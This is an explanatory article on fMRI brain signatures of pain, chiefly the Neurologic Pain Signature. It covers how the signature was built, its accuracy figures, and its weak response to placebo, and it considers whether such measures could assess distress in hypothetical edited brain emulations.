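# Brain signatures of pain and negative affect as measures of distress, in humans and in edited brain emulations

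## Pain, distress and the search for a measure beyond self-report

A brain signature of pain is a fixed pattern of weights over locations in the brain. Researchers learn the weights from one group of people, who rate painful stimuli while a scanner records their brain activity. To apply the signature to somebody new, they multiply the activity at each location in that person's scan by its weight and add up the results. The sum, called the signature response, should rise with the pain the person feels. The best-known example is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) presented in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. Related signatures, called affect decoders, are meant to measure negative emotion in general.

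People usually find out whether someone is in pain by asking. That does not work with a newborn, or with a patient who is barely conscious after a brain injury. It might also not work with a brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain, especially if someone has altered its circuits. When self-report is missing or unreliable, some other measure of suffering is needed. This problem is hypothetical for human emulations, since none exist, but it comes up in hospitals every day.

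### Nociception, pain and distress

Nociception is the nervous system's encoding of stimuli that harm the body or could harm it. It can happen without any feeling. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's nerves still respond to the damage, but the patient feels nothing.

In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field, revised its definition of pain for the first time since 1979. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". The clause about resemblance covers people who feel pain although no doctor can find an injury. According to a note to the definition, nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons, so pain is distinct from nociception,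 the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli.

The 1979 definition ended by counting as pain any experience "described" in terms of tissue damage, and critics objected that this seemed to require speech. The revisers first tried "perceived as such damage" instead, until the philosopher Murat Aydede and others pointed out that the new phrase could exclude groups they hoped to include, among them newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals. The revisers then consulted the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues. Singer pointed out that the 1979 wording confused what it is for someone to be in pain with how other people can tell. His group proposed defining pain purely as a kind of conscious experience and listing its signs separately, with neural signs alongside verbal and behavioural ones. A brain signature belongs on that list because, however well it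 performs, it is only a sign of pain.

Negative affect is any felt unpleasantness, including pain, fear, disgust and sadness. Distress, or suffering, is negative affect that is strong enough or lasts long enough to matter morally. A measurement could at best show how strong an unpleasant state is and how long it lasts, and someone would still have to judge whether that is enough to matter morally.

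Pain and distress can each occur without the other. Many people seek out the burn of chilli or the ache of a hard massage. These experiences still count as pain because they are somewhat unpleasant (under the 1979 notes, a pricking sensation that is not unpleasant should not be called pain), but the person welcomes them and sees no need for help. Grief can be among the worst things that happen to someone, yet it involves no tissue damage. For one of their experiments, Wager and colleagues recruited forty people who still felt intensely rejected after a recent romantic breakup and showed them photographs of their former partners in the scanner. A test that responded only to bodily pain would correctly give a low reading in that experiment, but it would not detect that these people were miserable.

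So a perfect pain detector would still not be a distress detector. It would raise the alarm over the chilli and miss the grief.

### Why self-report is the reference standard

Pain researchers judge all other evidence of pain against what people say about it, because pain is defined as an experience and only the person in pain has direct access to it. Everyone else has to infer it from evidence such as a burn, a grimace or a racing pulse, but each of these can occur without pain, and pain can occur without any of them. The 1979 notes add that when people have pain with no detectable cause, their reports don't distinguish their experience from that of people with an injury.

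Self-reports are still fallible. The draft of the 2020 notes said that others should accept a person's report of pain "as such" and respect it, but the final version says only that they should respect it. People can exaggerate or play down what they feel, and two people who both answer "six out of ten" may not feel the same thing. Wager and colleagues call self-report an imperfect measure and note that the very old, the very young, people with cognitive impairment and the minimally conscious have a limited ability to report pain. Raja and colleagues caution that being unable to communicate does not rule out being in pain.

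Researchers have to build brain measures of pain out of self-reports, so these measures cannot simply take over where reports are unavailable. Wager and colleagues trained the NPS to predict the ratings that volunteers gave to heat on the forearm, and they tested it by checking its output against more ratings. If the signature and a report later disagree, nothing in that procedure settles which of them is wrong. (IASP has advised against using brain scans to support or dispute somebody's claim of chronic pain.) Still, a doctor who finds that some pattern of activity accompanies reported pain in thousands of patients has a reason to worry on seeing it in a patient who can't speak. But the reason is only as good as the assumption that this patient's brain works like the others in whatever way matters for pain. That assumption is fairly safe for a healthy adult with a tube down her throat. It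 is less safe for a newborn, and less safe for an edited emulation than for any patient.

### What the scanner records

Most of these signatures use functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, which measures neural activity only indirectly. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels deliver extra oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, more than the cells use. Blood behaves differently in a magnetic field depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the scanner can detect the change in oxygen level. The resulting image is made up of voxels, small cubes of brain volume that are typically a few millimetres across.

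A cube of that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that fMRI cannot resolve individual neurons or the single electrical spikes they fire. If two populations of cells in one voxel do opposite jobs, the scan shows only their combined demand for blood.

The number in a voxel also means little on its own, since it varies with the scanner and the person, so researchers work with contrasts between conditions. In their first experiment, Wager and colleagues compared painful heat, averaging about 47 °C at the top level, with harmless warmth of about 41 °C. Subtracting one condition from the other removes what they share, such as the noise of the machine, the device resting on the skin and the boredom. The remaining difference includes more than pain, because strong heat also grabs attention and makes people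 want to pull their arm away. A contrast therefore narrows down what a pattern of activity could reflect, but researchers need further comparisons to separate pain from these other responses.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two measures of how well a test of this kind performs are sensitivity, the share of painful cases it detects, and specificity, the share of non-painful cases it correctly classes as non-painful. Suppose researchers have forty scans, twenty taken while people reported pain and twenty while they reported only warmth. The test classes a scan as painful if the signature response exceeds some threshold. If it detects eighteen of the twenty painful scans, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also wrongly classes five of the twenty warmth scans as painful, it has classed the other fifteen correctly, so its specificity is 75%.

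Raising the threshold would remove some of the five false alarms, but probably also some of the eighteen hits. Whether a false alarm is worse than a miss depends on how the measure is used. Someone deciding whether to give a mild painkiller to an unresponsive patient can tolerate false alarms, but a court weighing a claim for damages may not be able to.

Calculating either percentage also requires already knowing which category each scan belongs to. In the example, researchers sorted the scans using the participants' own reports. They cannot directly sort scans from a group that cannot report, so they cannot calculate sensitivity for that group in the same way. Applying the published figures for healthy volunteers to anyone else requires a separate argument.

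### Emulations and edits

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that, when it runs, it has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". The news summary *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes this definition from his article on the ethics of emulation. Whether such a model would feel anything is disputed, but if it would, Sandberg's worry about software that suffers is a practical one.

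Zanichelli and colleagues use causal structure to distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the processes that generate them, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, the model might write that its back hurts because the diarist often wrote so, but this would be no evidence that it had a sore back or anything resembling one.

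Some projects with similar names are not emulations by this standard. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model could predict scans well, but it would not copy any one person's brain circuits.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe three kinds of work needed to make an emulation. Researchers record the activity of the living brain. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace every neuron through the stack. Then they build a model from the wiring and adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity. Because the mapping destroys the brain, nobody can afterwards ask the original and the copy the same question and compare their answers.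 The copy can be checked only against the recordings made during life.

As of late 2026, nobody has done this for a human or even a mouse. The largest complete wiring map is of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, published by MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. In March, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, which The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported as the company's claim. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed later virtual-fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

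His main reason is that a wiring map leaves out so much. It gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of the signals that cross them or the electrical properties of each cell. The 2024 fly model behind Eon's demonstration fills the gap by giving every neuron identical properties. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and even *Building Brains on a Computer*, an optimistic essay from Asimov Press, puts the first human emulation decades away.

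An edited emulation is a brain emulation whose circuits someone has changed so that it no longer works like the scanned brain. The editor might delete a population of neurons, weaken the connections between two regions, or make certain cells respond less to a chemical messenger, perhaps to create a copy that concentrates better or cannot feel pain. Learning also changes connections, but it does so through the brain's own processes, whereas an edit comes from outside. An emulation can also differ from its original unintentionally. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that current models still mostly omit neuromodulation, the slow chemical tuning of whole circuits. Such an omission may change how a brain works as much as a deliberate edit would.

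### Why an edit can reach the report as well as the feeling

Nobody has edited a human emulation, so what follows is inference. To say "this hurts badly", a person has to notice the state, hold it in mind, compare it with earlier pains, apply a concept learned in childhood and find the words. An edit that affects any of these steps could distort or prevent the report without changing the suffering. Strokes that take away speech already do something like this. An edit could also remove the unpleasantness but leave habits of speech intact, so that the emulation would still say "ouch" at the usual moments.

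An editor also could not count on changing suffering without changing reports of it, or the reverse. In the fly map, just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, yet 12% show differences in wiring, by MRC LMB's count. Most of the sensory and motor neurons are the same in both sexes. The differences are concentrated in the regions between sensory input and motor output that guide behaviour, and they direct the same sensory information towards different actions. HHMI Janelia, the American research campus that worked on the map, says this supports the idea that "even modest changes in circuitry can exert brain-wide influence". This evidence concerns natural variation in insects, and behaviour rather than feeling, but it counts against the view that suffering and talk about suffering occupy separate compartments of the brain.

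Normal behaviour would not settle the matter. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined the wiring map of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, but its makers call it biologically meaningless. They built it to warn that a model with the wrong biology can still behave realistically. If engineers gave an edited emulation a trained interface for speech, its fluent remarks about how it felt might likewise depend more on the interface than on the state of the emulated brain.

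A further problem arises if editors judge their changes by what the emulation tells them. Suppose they try many changes and keep the ones after which it stops complaining. Some of those changes will have reduced its suffering, but others will only have damaged its ability to complain, and the editors could not tell which were which from the transcripts alone.

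## How the Neurologic Pain Signature was built and tested

How much a brain marker can add to a person's own report depends on how the marker was made. The NPS began with scans of 20 healthy volunteers, about 29 years old on average, taken by researchers at Columbia University in 2005 and 2006. Wager and colleagues published the result in 2013 together with three further studies, for a total of 114 people. People still quote their old accuracy figures. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging in neuropathic pain*, a 2026 review, repeats the best of them, a sensitivity and specificity of 94% or more, but describes the move into clinical use as only beginning.

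### The heat experiment

Each volunteer lay in the scanner with a small heated plate against the left forearm. Beforehand, the experimenters had tested a range of temperatures on that person's arm to see how the ratings rose with the heat. They then chose four temperatures for each person: one that produced harmless warmth, rated 1 on a nine-point scale, and three that were painful, rated 3, 5 and 7. The averages were 41.0, 43.3, 45.4 and 47.1 °C, but the temperature for a given rating could differ by a few degrees between people.

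Every participant received each level of heat 12 times. Each trial began with a warning cue and a few seconds of waiting, followed by ten seconds of heat, a pause, and a rating of how painful the heat had been.

### From brain maps to weights

Wager's group described the method most fully in a patent application, *fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, which has the same title as their article. They first chose which parts of the brain to use, based on Neurosynth, a database of the locations of brain activity reported in published scanning studies. They counted a study as being about pain if it used the word more than once per thousand words, which 224 of the 4,393 studies did. They then kept the voxels where pain studies reported activity unusually often or unusually rarely. These voxels made up about 9.5% of the brain's volume.

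This choice relied on other researchers' experiments, so the group could not have tailored it to their own volunteers. But it also means that activity in the other 90% of the brain has no effect on the score, even if it matters to how someone feels.

Next, they averaged the scanner signal over the 12 trials for each person at each heat level, using the period from 8 to 24 seconds after the heat began. An earlier window would have missed much of the blood response, which is slow, and much of the pain, which builds up during the heat. The averaging produced four brain maps per person, 80 in all, each paired with that person's average rating.

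The next step was to find weights that would predict the rating from each map. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors, but it doesn't work here because the selected area held roughly 10,000 voxels and there were only 80 maps. With so many more weights than observations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the ratings perfectly, and most of them do so by fitting noise that will be different in the next person.

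The group used a method called LASSO-PCR, which combines two techniques. PCR, or principal components regression, relies on the fact that many voxels rise and fall together. A computer finds the pattern of voxels that explains the most variation among the maps, then the pattern that explains the most of what is left, and so on. These patterns are the principal components. Eighty maps need at most 79 components to describe how they differ from their average, so each map can be described by at most 79 numbers, one for each component. The regression then predicts the ratings from those numbers instead of the voxels.

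Even so, 79 predictors are too many for 80 ratings. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) deals with this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. It minimises

sum of (rating − predicted rating)² + λ × sum of |b|

where each b is the coefficient of one component and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. A component that improves the predictions only slightly is not worth its penalty, so its coefficient goes to exactly zero. The useful components stay in, with somewhat smaller coefficients than ordinary regression would give them. Since each component is itself a pattern over voxels, the researchers could multiply every surviving pattern by its coefficient and add the patterns together. That gave them one weight for every voxel in the selected area.

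The choice of algorithm made little difference. Predictions from support vector regression, another common method, correlated above 0.99 with those from LASSO-PCR in most cases.

A formula fitted to 20 people will nearly always predict those same people's ratings well. To estimate how well it would work on new people, the researchers used leave-one-person-out cross-validation. They fitted the weights to 19 volunteers, used them to predict the twentieth's ratings, and repeated this for each volunteer. The predictions were off by 0.96 points on average and correlated with the real ratings at 0.74. The researchers also reshuffled the ratings and reran the analysis 5,000 times, which gave far worse predictions. The final signature, which later studies use, is fitted to all 20 volunteers.

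The Neurologic Pain Signature has positive weights in areas such as the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. More activity in these areas raises the score. The signature has negative weights in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and some visual areas, where more activity lowers the score.

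Within each person, pain and temperature rose together, so the signature might track the heat rather than the pain. The researchers used timing to separate the two, since pain peaks noticeably later than the heat that causes it. They estimated the usual course of the pain from 12 other people and compared it with the signature response from moment to moment. In every volunteer, the response matched the course of the pain (average correlation 0.89) better than that of the heat (0.76). This is decent evidence that the signature tracks something closer to pain than to temperature, although it could still be a late stage of nociception that usually accompanies pain.

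### The signature response

Written as a formula, the signature response is

R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each w is a weight, and each a is the activity in the matching voxel. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo analgesia* (2026) still uses this calculation.

Take an invented brain with three voxels, whose weights are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. During painful heat, their activity relative to rest is 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5. The signature response is

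(0.5 × 2.0) + (0.2 × 1.0) + (−0.3 × −0.5) = 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.35

The last voxel became less active than at rest, but because its weight is negative, this pushes the score up. During harmless warmth, the activity is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, which gives

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 1.0) + (−0.3 × 0.5) = 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.45

Total activity is almost the same in both cases (2.5 and 2.3), but the score for painful heat is three times as high. The score depends on where the activity is, so high total activity does not necessarily produce a high score.

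The sum also loses information. If the first voxel had an activity of 2.7 and the other two had none, the score would again be 1.35. Very different brain states can therefore produce the same signature response.

### The four studies of 2013

Wager and colleagues used a threshold test, like the one described above, and a forced-choice test. In the forced-choice test, they compared two brain maps from the same person and classified the one with the higher signature response as coming from the more painful condition.

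| Comparison | Threshold | Threshold chosen from | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (20 people): painful heat and warmth | 1.40 | the same data | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Study 1: painful heat and anticipation | 0.36 | the same data | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Study 1: painful heat and recall | 0.54 | the same data | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Study 2 (33 people): painful heat and warmth | 1.32 | the same data | 93% | 93% | 100% |
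| Study 3 (40 people): painful heat and warmth | 1.40 | study 1 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Study 3: painful heat and photograph of ex-partner | 1.40 | study 1 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Study 4 (21 people): painful heat and warmth, before the drug | 1.40 | study 1 | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Study 4: painful heat and warmth, during the drug | 1.61 | the same data | 86% | 62% | 76% |

The well-known figure of 94% or more comes from the volunteers of study 1. Cross-validation kept each person's own scans out of the weights used to score them, but the researchers chose the thresholds afterwards, picking the value that made the fewest errors in each comparison. The threshold was 0.36 for pain versus anticipation and 1.40 for pain versus warmth, so a signature response of 1.0 would count as pain in the first comparison but not in the second. For the comparison with warmth, the researchers also left out intermediate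 ratings, counting heat as painful only if its average rating was above 5.8 and as warm only if it was below 3.34. I would therefore treat 94% as about the best the method can do in easy conditions.

The low scores during anticipation are still informative, because waiting for a burn is unpleasant and grabs attention. The signature response stayed low until the heat arrived, and it was low again while people recalled the pain to rate it.

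In study 2, the researchers applied the signature, with its weights unchanged, to 33 new people in a different scanner with a stronger magnet. After each of 75 trials, the participants said whether the heat had hurt and how strong it was. The signature response correlated with reported pain at 0.73. On painful trials, it still predicted the ratings after the researchers adjusted for temperature, so it picked up some of the differences in pain between trials at the same temperature. The stronger magnet put the scores on a different scale, so the researchers had to estimate a new threshold, which was 1.32.

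In Study 3, the breakup experiment, participants looked at photographs of a former partner, each with a short phrase they had written to bring back the rejection, and at photographs of a close friend. Comparing these with painful heat was a demanding test because the photographs raised negative feelings about as much as the heat did and activated many of the same regions. The signature response did not distinguish the ex-partner from the friend (56% in forced choice, no better than chance), but it distinguished each of them from painful heat. Even within a single region that responded to both heat and rejection, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, the pattern of weights separated the two fairly well. A region that responds to both may therefore have a different pattern of activity for each.

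Study 3 also tests the threshold more realistically, because the researchers carried over the value of 1.40 from study 1 without adjusting it, although they used the same scanner. Specificity fell to 73% in the comparison with rejection, which means about eleven of the forty people scored above the pain threshold while looking at a photograph of their ex. About five did so while looking at one of a friend.

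Study 4 tested the effect of remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller. Each of the 21 participants received it twice through a drip, in doses chosen to relieve pain without making them drowsy. Once they knew they were getting it, and once the experimenters told them they were getting no drug. The signature response fell as the estimated drug concentration in the brain rose, and was 53% lower at the peak. The fall was the same whether or not people knew about the drug. If the signature had mainly followed expectations of relief, the open infusion should have lowered it more. Painful heat and warmth also became harder to tell apart during the infusion, as expected if the painful heat hurt less, though this last result rests on only three trials per condition.

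### Why forced choice does better

Blood vessels respond more strongly to neural activity in some people than in others. Suppose the person in the three-voxel example scores 1.35 for painful heat and 0.45 for warmth. With a threshold of 1.0, the test classifies both scans correctly. Someone who feels the same but whose blood response is half as strong scores 0.68 and 0.23, so the test misses the pain. Someone whose response is two and a half times as strong scores 3.38 and 1.13, so the test mistakes the warmth for pain. Forced choice gets all three people right because the strength of the blood response scales both of a person's scores by the same factor.

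The same goes for the scanner, which affects both of a person's maps alike. Forced choice also works when people use a rating scale differently. One person's five may be another's four, which makes even a perfect threshold test look inaccurate when researchers check it against ratings. Forced choice is a fair test as long as each person gives higher ratings to worse pain.

This advantage disappears when a person has only one scan, because the examiner has nothing to compare it with and must rely on a threshold. The most relevant figures are then the 85% and 78% from study 3, which fixed its threshold in advance. Those figures were obtained under conditions that don't hold for an unresponsive patient: the participants were healthy and about 21 years old, and the researchers averaged eight trials for each condition and knew to the second when the heat was on.

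A second scan helps only if the examiner knows how the person felt during at least one of the two. Somebody in constant pain cannot provide a pain-free scan. Forced choice also always labels one scan as more painful, even if neither state hurts. In study 2, it separated intense from mild warmth in 100% of cases, although the participants had rated both as painless. Wager and colleagues therefore recommended requiring a positive result on both tests when looking for abnormal sensitivity to pain.

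Forced choice also becomes less accurate as the two states become more alike. In study 1 it was right every time when a person's ratings differed by three points or more, 86% of the time when they differed by one to two points, and 69% of the time when they differed by half a point to one point. Accuracy would be at the low end of that range when judging whether a change has made a patient slightly better or slightly worse.

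The 2013 article warned that nobody had validated the signature for clinical pain, that it might be less accurate in patients, and that a low score could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. The patent application, however, described how insurance companies could use the signature to "sort out the embellishers and fraudulent claims".

### Pain from internal organs

A signature built from responses to painful heat on the forearm might detect only that kind of pain. Pain from the internal organs, or visceral pain, is a good test because it feels different. It is hard to locate and often seems to come from another part of the body. Many researchers have also thought that it relies on different brain systems.

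Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues (2020), in *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, applied the NPS to seven existing datasets from 165 people. In most of the visceral experiments, the original researchers had inflated a small balloon inside the organ. In a forced-choice test, the unpleasant condition had a higher NPS score than its comparison for 86.7% of people in the stomach study, 93.3% and 96.6% in two studies of the rectum, and 100% in the oesophagus study. The same was true for everyone in a study of painful pressure on the vulva and in two studies of heat on the skin. Across all seven datasets, only four people had a lower score in the unpleasant condition.

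These percentages are not fully comparable. In the rectal studies, participants reported severe discomfort rather than pain, because the urge to defecate usually becomes unbearable before the balloon hurts. The oesophageal study compared the balloon with rest, while the others used a condition in which participants knew that no pain was coming. Rest is probably easier to tell apart from the balloon, since it also lacks the cues and the expectation. One of the heat datasets matches study 2 from 2013 in number of participants, number of women and average age, so it probably isn't a new test.

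Despite those reservations, this is strong evidence that the signature generalises beyond skin pain. The strength of the response also had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of visceral pain or discomfort, even though the experimenters had adjusted the stimulus to each person. Stimulating the stomach or rectum produced a weaker response than heat or stimulating the oesophagus, and Van Oudenhove and colleagues suggest that systems outside the NPS contribute more to stomach and rectal sensations.

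The researchers also tried a single threshold across 18 other studies with 15 people each. Participants felt pain in six of these studies, and experienced negative emotions or did demanding mental tasks in the other twelve. To reduce differences between scanners, the researchers first adjusted each score for the overall strength of the activity in the map. The threshold then had a specificity of 92% and a sensitivity of 73%, so it missed about a quarter of the people in pain. A forced-choice test on the same studies might well have looked almost perfect. The researchers had again chosen the threshold that maximised overall accuracy on the data being tested, which favours a strict threshold when there are twice as many non-painful cases as painful ones.

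### Arthritic knees, naproxen and placebo

The volunteers in 2013 were young and had no pain disorders. In *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues (2022) used existing scans from two clinical trials in Barcelona, whose participants had knee osteoarthritis and were in their mid-sixties on average. While the patients were in the scanner, an experimenter pressed on their worse knee for ten seconds at a time, with rests in between. At the end, the patients rated the whole session once, from 0 to 10.

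The signature responded clearly to the pressure in both groups of patients, one of 23 and the other of 27. This is the more solid of the two results the researchers had hoped for. It shows that the pattern carries over to older people, to a diseased joint and to pressure instead of heat. But the scans measured only the response to applied pressure, so they don't show that the signature can detect the ache these patients live with.

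The 23 patients had come in on three days, once without treatment, once after a placebo pill and once after naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The average signature response was 2.11 without treatment, 2.47 after placebo and 2.05 after naproxen. López-Solà and colleagues report that naproxen lowered the response compared with placebo. The effect was small to medium, with a P value of 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

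Naproxen did not lower the signature response, which hardly changed compared with no treatment. But patients' average pain rating fell from 7.00 without treatment to 6.17 after naproxen, a clear improvement by the study's statistics. The researchers suggest that the sample was too small and too variable to reveal a change in the signature, which may be right. Even so, an observer who had only the scans would have had little reason to think the drug had helped.

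The group of 27 took placebo pills for 120 days, and neither their ratings nor their signature responses changed significantly. In the other group, a single placebo pill had no significant effect on either measure. Because the placebos didn't relieve pain, these results provide little evidence about whether placebo relief changes the signature response. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) had already examined that question in a much larger body of data, in which placebos reduced reported pain but barely changed the signature response.

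The two trials also show that a fixed threshold can fail badly. Without treatment, the average ratings were nearly identical, at 7.00 and 7.19, but the average signature responses were 2.11 and 20.43. López-Solà and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in magnet strength, voxel size and how the original teams scaled their images. These differences don't affect comparisons within a trial, but the threshold of 1.40 from 2013 would be meaningless in the second group.

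### Larger samples and repeated scans

By 2020, researchers had tried the NPS in more than 40 groups of participants. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough check of its basic performance. It combined eight studies with 295 healthy people and almost 16,000 single trials of heat, leaving out the 20 volunteers whose scans had produced the weights. Within each person, the signature response rose and fell with the pain ratings from trial to trial, which confirms the central claim of 2013. The effect was very large (d = 1.45, where 0.8 counts as large). The signature was much worse at showing which people reported more pain than others, and researchers have since built a separate measure for that purpose, described in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity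 Across Individuals*.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a person gets the same score twice. They used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if the differences between people stay the same from one measurement to the next and close to 0 if they don't. It was 0.84 within a single day, with an average of about 70 trials per person, 0.74 for sessions five days apart with 30 trials, and 0.46 for sessions a month apart with only five trials. The last figure may be lower because of the longer gap, the small number of trials, or both. The researchers found that excellent reliability took at least 60 trials. Applying painful heat to someone's arm that many times is acceptable for a paid volunteer who can ask to stop, but much harder to justify for a patient who is unable to ask.

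The agreement among these results is impressive, but they are less independent of each other than a reader might assume from the number of papers. Wager is an author of the original, visceral, knee and reliability papers, and all eight heat studies recruited their participants in New York or Colorado.

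## Pain that the signature tracks poorly

In nearly all the tests where the NPS did well, experimenters changed people's pain by changing the heat, the pressure or the dose of an opioid. The NPS does much less well at tracking how pain eases when someone trusts a treatment, how it differs between people who touch the same hot plate, or how it can go on for years after an injury has healed.

### Pain changed by thought and expectation

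Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, scanned 33 people while applying heat to their left forearms at temperatures between 44.3 and 49.3 °C. Participants simply felt the heat during some runs, and during others the researchers asked them to make the pain worse or milder using mental imagery and silent self-talk.

Temperature changed both the ratings and the NPS response, but trying to increase or decrease the pain by thinking detectably changed only the ratings. A t value is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty, and a value beyond about 2 is unlikely to be chance. For temperature, t was 17.6 in the ratings and 10.5 in the NPS response. For the difference between trying to increase the pain and trying to decrease it, t was 4.75 in the ratings and 0.13 in the NPS response.

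The thinking did change activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain involved in motivation. It became more active when people tried to reduce the pain and less active when they tried to increase it. Temperature did not affect its activity. In a statistical analysis, a pathway linking the accumbens to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accounted for the effect of the thinking on the ratings.

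The volunteers probably weren't just shading their ratings to suit the experimenters. Woo and colleagues point out that activity in this pathway predicted the ratings from trial to trial, and that animal studies connect the same structures with pain behaviour. But these areas also help people evaluate things, so a change in how the volunteers judged a sensation might look the same as a change in the sensation itself.

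With 33 people, the study could also have missed a small effect on the NPS. Placebo research offers far more data. Zunhammer and colleagues obtained individual scans of 603 healthy participants from 20 of the 28 placebo experiments that met their criteria. The placebo was a cream in half of these experiments, and an infusion, a nasal spray or sham acupuncture in others. Each experiment compared equally strong painful stimuli with and without the placebo. The placebos lowered pain ratings by an average of 11.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings fell by a statistically significant amount in 17 of the 20 experiments, but the NPS response did so in only three.

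The largest single experiment, reported in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024), tested 392 people from a sample of twins in Colorado. The researchers introduced the same cream once as Prodicaine, an effective painkiller, and once as a control cream with no effect. To make this convincing, they showed participants ratings that earlier volunteers had supposedly given, then secretly used milder heat on the skin treated with "Prodicaine". In the scanner, they used the same temperatures for both creams. They also applied painful pressure, which they had not used in the deception.

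Participants reported less pain with Prodicaine. For heat, the average rating fell from 0.183 to 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.172 means "moderate" and 0.061 means "weak". The cream also reduced ratings of pressure pain, even though the misleading demonstration had not involved pressure. The NPS response did not change significantly for either kind of pain. The data favoured no effect on the NPS response over some effect by odds of 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure.

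The table compares these results on a common scale, with each average fall divided by a measure of how much the results vary. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Comparison | Fall in ratings | Fall in NPS response |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, 20 experiments | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Placebo, two of those experiments | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Remifentanil, the same two experiments | 0.77 | 1.10 |
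| Heat lowered by 0.4 °C, separate study | 0.63 | about 0.4 |
| Prodicaine, heat | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Prodicaine, pressure | 0.34 | −0.02 |

The rows for remifentanil, the opioid tested in study 4 of the 2013 paper, are the most informative. Participants reported about equal pain relief from the drug and the placebo, but the drug lowered the NPS response ten times as much. These two experiments had only 43 participants between them, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Lowering the heat by 0.4 °C also relieved pain about as much as a placebo did, but lowered the NPS response about five times as much. The signature can therefore register relief of this size when it comes from a weaker stimulus.

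Placebos may still have some effect on the NPS. When Zunhammer and colleagues looked only at people who reported more relief than was typical in their experiment, the fall in the NPS response was 0.22, which is small but clearly above zero. In the Prodicaine experiment, too, people who reported more relief tended to have larger falls in the NPS response, even though the average response did not change. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues caution that such correlations don't show that the placebo caused the fall. For example, if one patch of someone's skin is less sensitive than another, heat on that patch will produce both a lower pain rating and a lower NPS response, whatever cream is on it.

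The way experimenters induce the expectation might also matter. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* covers 409 people from 16 of the same 20 experiments. Relief was more closely related to falls in the NPS response when experimenters combined a verbal suggestion with a staged experience of relief (a correlation of 0.19) than when they used words alone (0.10). The evidence for this difference is weak. The article reports a two-tailed P value of 0.034, but its t value of 1.83 corresponds to a two-tailed P value of about 0.07. The Prodicaine experiment also included a staged experience of relief, but the average NPS response did not fall.

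### What the gap between ratings and signature means

One interpretation is that the NPS misses part of what people feel. The participants said they were in less pain, and self-report is the reference standard. Zunhammer and colleagues accept this possibility, describing the NPS as an incomplete model of pain and inferring that other processes must contribute to what people report.

The other interpretation is that placebos mainly change how people evaluate and describe their pain, while nociception continues much as before. Ratings can be influenced this way because participants usually know which treatment they are supposed to be getting. Zunhammer and colleagues therefore judged the ratings in the original experiments to be at high risk of bias. They judged the risk to be low for the NPS, which did not depend on self-report and was unknown when the researchers ran those experiments.

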